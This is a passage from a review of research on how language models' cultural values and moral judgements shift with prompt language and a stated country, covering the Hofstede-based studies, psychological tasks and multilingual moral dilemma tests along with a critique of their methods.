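*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the first large attempt, kept the multiple-choice form but used new questions about matters such as family, work and health. GPT-4 wrote the 2,953 questions, each with two options representing opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions, and students in the research group checked them by hand. The team tested 17 models in late 2023 but tested only GPT-3.5 in other languages, using machine translations into German and Chinese.

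GPT-3.5 leaned most towards competition and achievement in English, and most towards long-term planning and indulgence in German. In all three languages, though, its six scores were closer to those of the United States than to those of Germany or China. This comparison treats percentages of answers as Hofstede scores, but the two scales may not match. For example, a model that picks the individualist option 49% of the time is treated like a country with an individualism score of 49.

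In a small side test, Wang and colleagues removed the options from 60 questions and let GPT-4 answer freely. It set out both sides and favoured neither in five-sixths of its answers. Forcing a choice can therefore expose a leaning that users asking for advice would seldom see in GPT-4's ordinary answers.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, asked models for advice instead of opinions but still told them to pick a side. In one dilemma, the user's family has weak immune systems. A medicine would help protect them if everyone took it, but it gives the user constant nausea and migraines. The model has to say whether the user should take it and suffer or put their own health first. Taking the medicine counts as collectivist and refusing it as individualist.

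The team prepared 50 dilemmas for each of Hofstede's six dimensions except indulgence. They wrote all 50 for individualism themselves and used GPT-3.5 to write 40 of the 50 for each of the others. They chose 36 countries and their languages, avoiding Spanish and Arabic because so many countries share them. They gave the models each dilemma in two forms: in the local language with no country named, and in English with an instruction to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country.

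The table shows how closely the share of a given type of answer followed the countries' Hofstede scores. "Language" means that only the prompt's language changed, and "country" means that the prompt was in English and named the country.

| Model | IDV, language | IDV, country | PDI, language | PDI, country | UAI, language | UAI, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.49 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
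| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Command R+ | −0.13 | 0.46 | −0.39 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Gemma | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.40 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.35 |

With about 36 countries, a correlation must reach roughly 0.33 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The asterisks in the original table cannot refer to this test, since they mark a correlation of −0.04 as highly significant. On individualism, GPT-4 and GPT-4o pass the threshold when only the language changes, while the other three models fall well below it. For the languages most common on the internet, GPT-4o's correlation rises to 0.71. GPT-4o also followed the human individualism scores more closely than any other model in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's questionnaire study.

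On uncertainty avoidance, naming the country produces a correlation between 0.27 and 0.39 in four of the five models, while changing the language produces no correlation above 0.04 in any of the five.

The power distance results are hard to interpret. GPT-4's correlation is −0.49 when the prompt names the country, although naming a country in English worked well for power distance in the questionnaire study. A model may correctly identify a country as hierarchical but still advise its people to stand up to authority, or the analysis may have counted the egalitarian answers instead of the hierarchical ones. Until the cause is known, these figures don't support any conclusion about power distance.

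Some preferences hardly depended on the country or the language. More than 80% of answers favoured the long-term option, even for countries such as Mongolia and Georgia, where Hofstede's scores indicate a short-term orientation. Every model's answers also favoured cooperation over competition.

Naming a country also produced caricatures. When a user presented as Russian asked whether to download social media, Command R+ recommended abandoning "weak American social media platforms" and drinking vodka with friends. Llama 3 used the word "comrade" in most of its Russian answers and made up an Armenian proverb. Such answers can bring a model's score closer to a country's without improving its advice to people from that country.

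### Ten dilemmas in four conditions

In an April 2026 study, independent researcher Jeripity Venkata asked newer models for open-ended advice instead of a forced choice. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" One user wants to leave a degree that their parents chose and went into debt for. Another is the eldest child of ageing parents and has a job offer abroad. A third wants to see a therapist, but their family fears the shame.

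Each dilemma could appear in four conditions:

- In English, with no country named.
- In a local language, with no country named.
- In the local language, with the country named.
- In English, with the country named.

One dilemma concerns an arranged marriage. The user's family has found a partner who is educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the user feels no emotional connection. The relatives reply that feelings grow after commitment, and they have already begun making plans. The first condition presents this story in English. For India, the second uses a Hindi machine translation, the third inserts the Hindi for "I am from India" before the final question, and the fourth inserts that sentence into the English version.

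The two versions that don't mention a country test which values the model expresses by default. Comparing the two that mention India shows the effect of writing in Hindi when the prompt already includes the user's country.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, then graded every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged the two grades. Of the 840 replies, 30 were to the English dilemmas with no country specified and served as the American baseline. Each of the nine other countries had 90 replies. The table gives the averages over the three models and ten dilemmas.

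| Language (country) | Local language, no country | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (India) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japanese (Japan) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Chinese (China) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Korean (South Korea) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russian (Russia) | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| German (Germany) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
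| Portuguese (Brazil) | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| English (Nigeria) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| English (United States) | 4.23 | – | – |

When the prompt names no country, advice is similarly individualist in every language except Hindi. The seven other foreign languages average 4.01, about 0.2 below American English, and Chinese scores nearly as high as German. Hindi scores more than a point below English.

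Nigeria provides a check on these figures because Jeripity Venkata used English as the local language there. The two Nigerian conditions that name the country therefore consist of identical prompts. They scored 3.77 and 3.78, so repeating the same questions changed the score by only 0.01.

The Nigerian prompts that name no country are likewise identical to the American baseline, and the scores were 4.17 and 4.23. These prompts gave the models no indication of the user's country, but the graders' instructions stated it and left out the dilemma. A grader with a fixed idea of Nigerians might have marked the same reply differently, but on average this seems to have happened very little.

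Knowing the user's nationality could have influenced the graders more for India. They knew that the user was Indian in all three conditions, and all three scores are close to 3. Jeripity Venkata considers whether the formal tone of Hindi might make advice sound more deferential, but that cannot explain the score of 3.05 for English prompts that mention India. Either the models react to Hindi much as they react to "I am from India", or the graders give lower marks to any reply meant for an Indian. To find out which, someone could have the graders score the baseline English replies again after telling them that the user was Indian. Jeripity Venkata has published all the replies, so this test would be easy to run.

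The wording of the dilemmas probably raises the scores in every language. The newly married woman writes that she does not want to give up her career, and the anxious user's doctor has recommended seeing a therapist. A reply that respects her wish or repeats the doctor's sound advice counts as individualist. An average near 4 is therefore weak evidence that the models would push an undecided person towards independence.

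The stories also contain hints about the user's background. Even in English, a family that arranges marriages or fears humiliation in the community suggests that the user may not be a typical American. If the models respond to these hints, their English answers are already partly adapted to such a user, and the measured effect of changing the language will be smaller than with a neutral story.

### Differences between the three models

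When the prompt named a country, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.144, raised Gemini's by 0.139 and raised GPT-5.4's by 0.094. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the local language cues Claude to give more collectivist advice and Gemini to give more individualist advice, while GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country.

These differences are too uncertain to justify describing the three models separately. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if language had no effect, are 0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4. Running three tests makes a false positive more likely, so the standard correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167. None of the results meets it, though Claude's misses by very little. Gemini and GPT-5.4 moved in the same direction and differ by less than 0.05 points, which is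 weak evidence that language affects one and not the other.

The conditions that named no country are more relevant to people who simply write in their own language. In these, Gemini shifted the other way, giving advice that was 0.75 standard deviations more collectivist in the local languages than in English. Claude and GPT-5.4 also gave more collectivist advice, by 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranges for both include zero. The baseline is only ten English replies per model, and the graders knew the country here too.

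Gemini's two results are compatible. Naming a country in English made the model's advice 1.21 standard deviations more collectivist. Naming it in the local language had a weaker effect, so the local-language replies look individualist by comparison. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar pattern with questionnaires, where naming a country worked better in English than in the country's own language.

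### The mistaken comparison with local values

Jeripity Venkata also tried to measure how far the advice was from what people in each country believe. The gap is the grade of the reply minus the average answer to a World Values Survey question, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. The average gap was +0.76, which is the basis for the study's main finding that all three models are too individualist for their users. Japan was the only exception, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of Japan in the training data.

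Neither number is reliable, because the study matched most of the dilemmas with the wrong survey questions. The next table compares the study's labels with the wording of the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | Question | Label in the study | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
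| Keeping a career after marriage | Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative | Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Seeing a therapist, religious event or career | Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

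Only the last row is right, so eight of the ten dilemmas have the wrong comparison. The survey does include obedience as a quality children should learn, but that item is Q17.

The error seems to affect the numbers as well as the labels. Germany gets 2.09 for "gender roles", which would make it more traditional than Russia, South Korea and Japan. The figure makes more sense as a measure of trust in universities. In the World Values Survey (2023), about three quarters of respondents in Germany had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in universities.

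India's figure for the arranged marriage is 2.39, so a balanced reply to an Indian user, graded 3, would count as 0.61 points too individualist. But the 2.39 appears to reflect Indians' views on respect for authority in general, which have little to do with whether someone should marry a person they feel nothing for.

The conversion to the 1–5 scale is also wrong. Under the study's formula, a country gets 5.00 only if every respondent chooses the last answer on the scale. Mexico gets 5.00 on Q71, but in the World Values Survey (2024) data only 54% of Mexicans had no confidence at all in their government. The average answer in Mexico was 3.32 out of 4, which the formula converts to 4.10.

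The country figures appear to run from the lowest country to the highest instead of from one end of the answer scale to the other. If so, a 5 for a country means only that it ranks highest, while a 5 from the graders means "strongly individualist", and a gap of zero between the two does not mean that they agree. Jeripity Venkata reports that the average gap is significantly different from zero, but in that case the result does not show that the graders' scores and the country figures disagree.

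Japan is an exception because of the same figures. It gets 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, two about marriage and two about religion. Jeripity Venkata cites the high acceptance of divorce in Japan, but the marriage figure matches the World Values Survey (2023) question about authority, in which 81% of respondents in Japan said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing.

Leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender slightly widens the gap for Japan, to −0.48, which Jeripity Venkata presents as a sign of robustness. Five of the seven remaining dilemmas still use questions about the government or male executives. The other two use the right question, on religion, but place Japan at the top of a stretched scale.

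Even taken at face value, the study's tables of grades and survey figures contradict the statement that the gap is largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), because they give gaps of about +1.2 for both Russia and China.

Comparisons between models are still valid, because the survey figures cancel out when two models answer for the same countries, just as Hofstede's constant C does. The average gap between advice and survey figures is 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini, so Gemini's advice was almost half a point less individualist than that of the other two. This is about twice the usual difference between English and another language.

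### Debate statements in English and Chinese

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) object that questions written to fit Hofstede's dimensions seldom come up in ordinary conversation. They instead drew 281 statements, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory" and "Unpaid internships should be banned", from Kialo, a website where people argue for and against a claim.

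The study used GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 from China. The models first identified, in English and in Chinese, which dimensions were relevant to each statement. They then rated what agreeing with the statement would indicate on those dimensions, from −2 to 2. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory counts as −2 on individualism, and disagreeing counts as 2.

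The same four models then took the test, arguing both sides of each statement before agreeing or disagreeing. Their scores are the averages of the resulting points.

| Model | IDV, English → Chinese | PDI, English → Chinese | UAI, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 → 0.12 | −0.10 → −0.25 | −0.67 → −0.41 |
| Llama 3 | 0.35 → 0.25 | −0.52 → −0.31 | 0.07 → −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.19 → 0.13 | −0.22 → −0.43 | −0.11 → −0.11 |
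| Qwen 2.5 | 0.04 → 0.13 | −0.07 → −0.04 | −0.74 → −0.48 |

In Chinese, three of the four models were less individualist, by no more than 0.10 on a scale four points long. Qwen was slightly more individualist.

Six dimensions and four models give 24 comparisons between English and Chinese, most of which showed no statistically significant difference. Negru and colleagues single out four that did: GPT-4.1 on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek-R1 on power distance and long-term orientation. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference. DeepSeek-R1's result for long-term orientation is doubtful because its score fell just from 1.09 to 1.00. Only 24 statements measure that dimension, so a single reversed answer could account for the change.

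DeepSeek-R1's power distance score fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese, meaning it objected to inequality more often in Chinese. If each of the 68 statements counts for one point, the fall equals about seven reversed answers. Human scores differ in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1's rise in uncertainty avoidance is also opposite to the human difference, but its rise in long-term orientation matches it.

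The same models labelled the statements and took the test, which is somewhat circular, because how individualist they appear depends on which statements they labelled as individualist. Four people checked the labels of 56 statements. They accepted about 95% of the models' decisions on relevance, and their combined ratings were usually within 0.6 points of the models'. But these people came from the United States and Europe, and their individual ratings differed by more than a point on average on three of the dimensions.

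The labels matter less for comparing languages, because each statement has the same label in both. Translation is a bigger concern, since Negru and colleagues used Google Translate for the Chinese versions and no Chinese speaker checked them.

The study's main conclusion is that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. The evidence is that the American models answering in English differed from the Chinese models answering in Chinese in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people on all six dimensions.

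This comparison used only statements on which the two groups gave different answers, which makes any difference look much larger. Suppose two groups respond to 100 statements and give the same answer to 90. On the other ten, the first group takes the individualist side six times and the second group four times. The groups are 20 percentage points apart on those ten statements, but 2 points apart on all 100.

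Across all the statements, the American models answering in English and the Chinese models answering in Chinese differ little. They average 0.25 and 0.13 respectively on individualism, −0.31 and −0.24 on power distance, and practically the same on uncertainty avoidance. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, both answering in Chinese, are 0.39 apart on power distance, about five times the difference between the American and Chinese averages. Because the comparison changes both the developer and the language, it could not separate their effects even if the differences were larger. It gives little reason to revise the finding from questionnaires that Chinese companies' models do not default to Chinese values.

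### Where the studies agree

Naming a country usually affects advice more than writing in its language. In Jeripity Venkata's study, replies to English dilemmas that named no country averaged 4.23. With Nigeria excluded, the average fell to 3.91 when the dilemmas were in the local language and to 3.70 when they were in English and named the country. Across the five models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested, the average individualism correlation was 0.18 for language alone and 0.36 for a named country. The questionnaire studies, which used different models and methods, also found that naming a country had the larger effect.

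Individualism is also the dimension on which prompt language most often shifts models in the same direction as people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed the human pattern when giving advice. In Jeripity Venkata's study, advice was less individualist in all eight foreign languages than in English, and three of the four models tested by Negru and colleagues were slightly less individualist in Chinese. These effects are small, except for the drop in Hindi. None of the studies found a comparable pattern for power distance, and neither did the questionnaire studies.

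Models treat people who say they are Japanese as collectivist, and the evidence does not depend on the faulty survey figures. Saying "I am from Japan" in an English prompt lowered the average grade from 4.23 to 3.50, as did saying "I am from China". Writing in Japanese without mentioning Japan lowered it only to 3.90. Kharchenko and colleagues likewise found that models mostly gave collectivist answers for Japan and individualist ones for the United States. They call this inaccurate because they used the revised individualism scores, but the answers would match Hofstede's original scores.

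The topic of a question can matter more than its language. In *CDEval*, GPT-4 chose the individualist option 44% of the time in questions about work and 62% in questions about lifestyle. Jeripity Venkata reports a similar contrast, but as differences from the faulty survey figures. Adding those figures back recovers the original grades, which average about 4.3 for keeping a career after marriage, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The grades for the arranged marriage and the manager differ by more than a point, while the grades in English and Chinese differ by 0.28 when no country is named.

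## Psychological experiments and moral judgements in several languages

Besides using Hofstede's questionnaire, psychologists compare cultures by asking people to explain a stranger's behaviour, pair up words or judge a moral dilemma. Researchers have given chat models many of the same tasks in several languages. An influential study of two older models found that both became more collectivist in Chinese, as cultural psychology predicts. Experiments on newer models have found smaller or contradictory effects. Chat models' moral judgements also vary with the prompt language, but the variation seldom matches the differences between the countries where people speak those languages.

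### Social orientation and thinking style

In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang tested a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that each model completed every task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, with a reset between runs.

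Some of the tasks measure social orientation, which is independent if someone puts personal goals first and interdependent if they put relationships and the group first. The others measure thinking style. An analytic thinker looks at things separately from their context and relies on formal logic, while a holistic thinker pays more attention to context and intuition. *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), an announcement from Lu's business school, MIT Sloan, gives Americans as the example of the independent and analytic pattern and Chinese people as the example of the interdependent and holistic one.

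The table shows the seven tasks as listed in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025), a critique of the study.

| Task | What the model did | Answers in Chinese, compared with English | Bears on individualism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three collectivism scales | Rated statements about loyalty to a group | More collectivist | Yes |
| Overlapping circles | Chose a pair of circles to show how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues | More overlap | Yes |
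| Attribution | Rated how far personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour | More weight on circumstances | Indirectly |
| Syllogisms | Judged arguments that are valid but have an absurd conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants | More often rejected | No |
| Expectation of change | Estimated, for example, how likely two fighting kindergarteners are to become lovers as adults | Higher probability | No |

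The collectivism scales define individualism differently from Hofstede. His four questions are about what people want from a job, whereas the scales include the statement "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties", quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. The scales also measure individual people, which Hofstede's module does not. The thinking-style tasks are even less like Hofstede's individualism, because someone can blame a colleague's lateness on traffic without putting the group first. None of the seven tasks measures power distance or uncertainty avoidance.

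Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Psychologists usually measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here, the individual answers come from repeated runs of one model. Sun and Wang report that Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes these answers nearly identical. With so little spread, even a slight shift in the average can produce a large d, so users might not notice a "medium to large" effect.

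Lu and colleagues also asked the models to recommend advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. One insurance slogan was "Your future, your peace of mind" and the other was "Your family's future, your promise". The models favoured the family slogan more in Chinese and the personal one more in English. A human consultant might make the same choice, since a client who writes in Chinese probably has Chinese customers. The result could therefore reflect a guess about the audience instead of a change in the models' default values.

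Finally, the researchers tried cultural prompting, keeping the questions in English but telling each model that it was an average person born and living in China. The answers became more interdependent and holistic, and closely resembled those the models gave in Chinese. In the questionnaire studies, by contrast, naming a country had a much larger effect than changing the language.

### Experiments with newer models

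Sun and Wang object that Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 items per task and did not release them. They wrote their own sets of 30 to 60 items and used them to test eight models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. Over all eight, the difference between English and Chinese was close to zero in each of four experiments, with d between −0.004 and 0.045.

This looks like a failed replication, but the experiments differ too much from the originals to confirm it. One question in the experiment meant to replace the collectivism scales, for example, is how likely two people in conflict are to get on better in future. The answer measures belief in change and has little to do with individualism.

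In the attribution experiment, the models had to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could hide any effect of language alone. The results also appear to be averages over all 120 ratings, combining statements that blamed the person with statements that blamed the situation. If so, a model that blamed the situation more and the person less in Chinese could show no difference between the languages.

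Sun and Wang's most relevant result comes from an extra test that reused the overlapping circles. Only ERNIE chose differently in the two languages, and GPT-4.1 did not show the shift that Lu and colleagues had found in GPT-4. The test had just four items, too few for firm conclusions.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran eight tasks on thinking style and emotion. They used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for the tasks that involved text or describing pictures, and asked each question 100 times per model and language. In one task, the models had to pick the two most closely related items from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. *Limits of a Second Language*, a paper on communication in management teams, explains that Westerners tend to group words by category (seagull and dog) and Chinese people by relationship (seagull and sky).

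The next table shows the two models separately. Hu and colleagues do not give GPT-4o's word-pairing scores in the text of their results, but the scores can be calculated from the averages they report.

| Measure | GPT-4o, English → Chinese | ERNIE 4.5, English → Chinese | Change expected from human studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming the individual (1 to 7) | 4.65 → 4.70 | 4.84 → 4.66 | Fall |
| Pairing words by relationship | 7.30 → 8.90 | 6.78 → 5.30 | Rise |
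| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | 8.75 → 8.57 | 13.06 → 11.56 | Rise |

Language had a large effect on how each model paired words, but in opposite directions. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction as humans, and ERNIE, the Chinese model, shifted almost as much the other way. Hu and colleagues conclude that language had no effect because they averaged the two models, which nearly cancels out the shifts (d = 0.03).

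The attribution task gave the most human-like result. In Chinese the models put slightly more weight on collective causes (3.05 against 2.93, d = 0.34) and slightly less on individual ones (4.68 against 4.74, d = 0.23). Both changes are about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the drop for individual causes came entirely from ERNIE.

A task on emotions shows that d can be misleading for a model. Americans tend to want excitement more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to want calm more, but the models rated both higher in English. For calm, the difference was only 0.21 points, yet d was 0.92 because the answers varied so little. Prompted in English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the top rating of 5 in every run. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner, which may hide any cultural leaning.

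Other work on thinking style is just as mixed. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models' attention to context in pictures depends on whether they answer in Japanese or English. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that", from different viewpoints. Chinese speakers switched between their own viewpoint and another person's more easily than English speakers did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly differed between the languages. In four conditions, the share that fitted a given interpretation differed by at most six percentage points.

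### Moral values across countries

If a model picked up local values along with a language, its moral judgements should differ between languages roughly as people's judgements differ between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart about how justifiable actions such as cheating on taxes or having an abortion are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question ten times in each language the surveys had used.

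The answers varied considerably by language, but they matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also understated the moral distance between "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest of the world, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The pattern depended on the topic:

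- On cheating, such as dodging fares or taking bribes, the model condemned the behaviour almost completely in every language, usually more harshly than people do.
- On personal matters, such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the views of people in WEIRD countries.
- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, it was more accepting than people outside those countries.
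- On political violence, which people reject nearly everywhere, it often gave middling answers and varied more between countries than people do.

Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the model's judgements on personal matters. They describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but also write that its answers move towards the WEIRD range, where people are more accepting. The second description is more plausible because it agrees with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's finding that models rated homosexuality as far more justifiable than people did on average.

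Some of the lost diversity is unavoidable when language is the only cue. The surveys in Argentina, Chile and Guatemala used only Spanish, so the model's scores for the three countries are necessarily identical. A shared language cannot explain the shrinking distance between countries such as Germany and Egypt.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), an earlier and much larger comparison, reached a similarly negative result. It tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on trolley problems, which ask whom to save when not everyone can survive. Most models did not agree closely with the 40 million human answers from over 200 countries. Agreement was about the same in languages with a lot of training text as in those with little.

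Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, did find a large gap between languages. The revised version of their paper covers 13 downloadable models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. One of their tests uses dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged themselves, so a model gets credit for agreeing with people who speak the language of the prompt. The scores are F1 values, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

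| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The Hindi score is so low that the main cause may be poor handling of the task in Hindi rather than values. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 if two answers are equally common. Farid and colleagues also found that Qwen 3.5 27B, the model they examined most closely, produced shorter reasoning in Hindi.

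Qwen's explanations varied less across languages than the verdicts did. They focused mostly on consequences in five of the six languages and put more emphasis on duty only in Hindi. Farid and colleagues link the Hindi result to South Asian norms of obligation, but one model in one language is weak evidence for that.

### Verdicts in English and Chinese

A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese, so the language of either step could change its verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two effects in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They collected 847 English stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, adapted 1,048 Chinese dilemmas to the same format and translated each set into the other language.

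In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Across 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, verdicts were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese (d = −0.64). Guilty verdicts fell by between 1.1 and 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

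Nine of the models also judged versions that mixed languages, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. For the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved a model's share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language.

That conclusion holds for the overall share of guilty verdicts but not for individual stories. Changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, and in some models considerably more. Many of those reversals must have cancelled out, with some people going from guilty to innocent and others from innocent to guilty. For a user who asks about one situation, the reversals matter more than the smaller average shift.

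The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model to act as a native Chinese speaker, which is similar to cultural prompting. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts. Either the native-speaker instruction or the shorter reasoning could explain part of the difference.

Li and colleagues found little sign that the models adopted different moral priorities in Chinese. They measured how strongly considerations such as harm, equality, loyalty and authority predicted a guilty verdict. The ranking was similar in all the language conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88. These results suggest that the models became more forgiving in Chinese rather than more collectivist.

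*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) proposed a more specific explanation for why models' moral judgements differ between languages. Where officials are corrupt and courts unreliable, people may see a bribe or tax evasion as an acceptable way to get by, and models may pick up this attitude from their writing. Powdthavee preregistered the predictions and tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali.

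The first study, with 48,128 ratings, found no support for the idea. Its questions mentioned the institution openly, for example by asking whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally for a permit. The second study added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. Ratings of these versions varied more between languages than ratings of private dilemmas about friendship or fairness (d = 1.11). The main planned comparison, between the unclear and the openly worded versions, was not significant (p = 0.086).

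Differences between languages were also not significantly correlated with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom (r = 0.158, p = 0.206). When Powdthavee left out Chinese after seeing the results, the correlation rose to 0.517 (p = 0.033). Any of the nine languages could have been left out, which makes a chance finding more likely, so this result needs a new study that excludes Chinese from the start. The differences between languages were also small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.34 on a five-point scale for each unclear scenario.

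In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of AI agents in 16 languages and found that the effect of safety instructions on group behaviour correlated with national power distance at r = 0.474 (p = 0.064). With 16 languages, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.03 to 0.79, which includes zero. The correlation is with the effect of the instructions, not with how hierarchically the agents behaved.

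### Bilingual people

Bilingual people also answer differently depending on which language they use. In 2005, Anne-Wil Harzing compared students in 24 countries who filled in a questionnaire either in English or in their own language. The differences between countries were smaller in English, but they did not disappear.

Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed in 2000 that people who know two cultures can switch between ways of interpreting events. Their participants in Hong Kong saw either American or Chinese cultural symbols and then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen Chinese symbols put more weight on outside influences, such as the other fish. The experiment prompted the switch with pictures, so it supports the idea of cultural frames but does not measure an effect of language.

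The best-known effect of language on moral judgement is that reading a dilemma in a foreign language can make people much more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. In an experiment that Albert Costa and colleagues published in 2014, about a third of participants would push a man off a bridge to save five others when the dilemma was in a foreign language, compared with about a fifth when it was in their native language. Li and colleagues compare this with their models' leniency in Chinese, but the resemblance is loose, because sacrificing one person to save five is different from forgiving someone who behaved badly.

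The effect in humans also seems to come from using any foreign language, not from the culture attached to it. A common explanation is that a foreign language feels less emotional. A model has no childhood language with stronger feelings attached, although it may have been trained on far more text in one language than in another. If the same mechanism applied to models, those trained mainly on Chinese should become more lenient in English, not in Chinese.

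A Japanese student in Harzing's study who answers in English still grew up in Japan, and that background continues to shape the answers. When a user writes to a model without naming a country, however, the language is often the model's only clue to where the user comes from. A bilingual person also understands both versions of a question and can notice if translation has changed its meaning, whereas a model in these experiments is given one version at a time.

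## How stable and valid the scores are

Chat models usually give the same answer when asked exactly the same question again, but they often change it when the wording, the order of the options or the format changes. Translation also changes the wording, so part of the apparent effect of language may come from rewording alone. It is also somewhat uncertain what the questions measure, in people as well as in models.

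### Repeated runs and reworded questions

In the eleven-language study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, an average of 87.2% of a model's answers to the same prompt matched its most common answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most consistent model at 93.7% and Llama 3.1 the least at 76.3%. The prompt language made hardly any difference to consistency. The twelve runs of each prompt differed only in temperature (0 or 1) and in whether the model was told it was a helpful assistant, so they test little beyond chance variation.

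At 87% agreement, one or two of the twelve answers differ from the rest. If those answers are to an individualism question and differ by one step, they move the score by 4 or 5 points, which is small compared with the 34-point gap between the languages with the highest and lowest individualism scores.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested rewording as well as repetition. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, each in its original form and eleven altered forms, and asked each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of questions on which the 25 answers to an altered form had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. 70B, 8B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

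| Change to the question | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped in a word | 73% | 76% | 63% | 31% |
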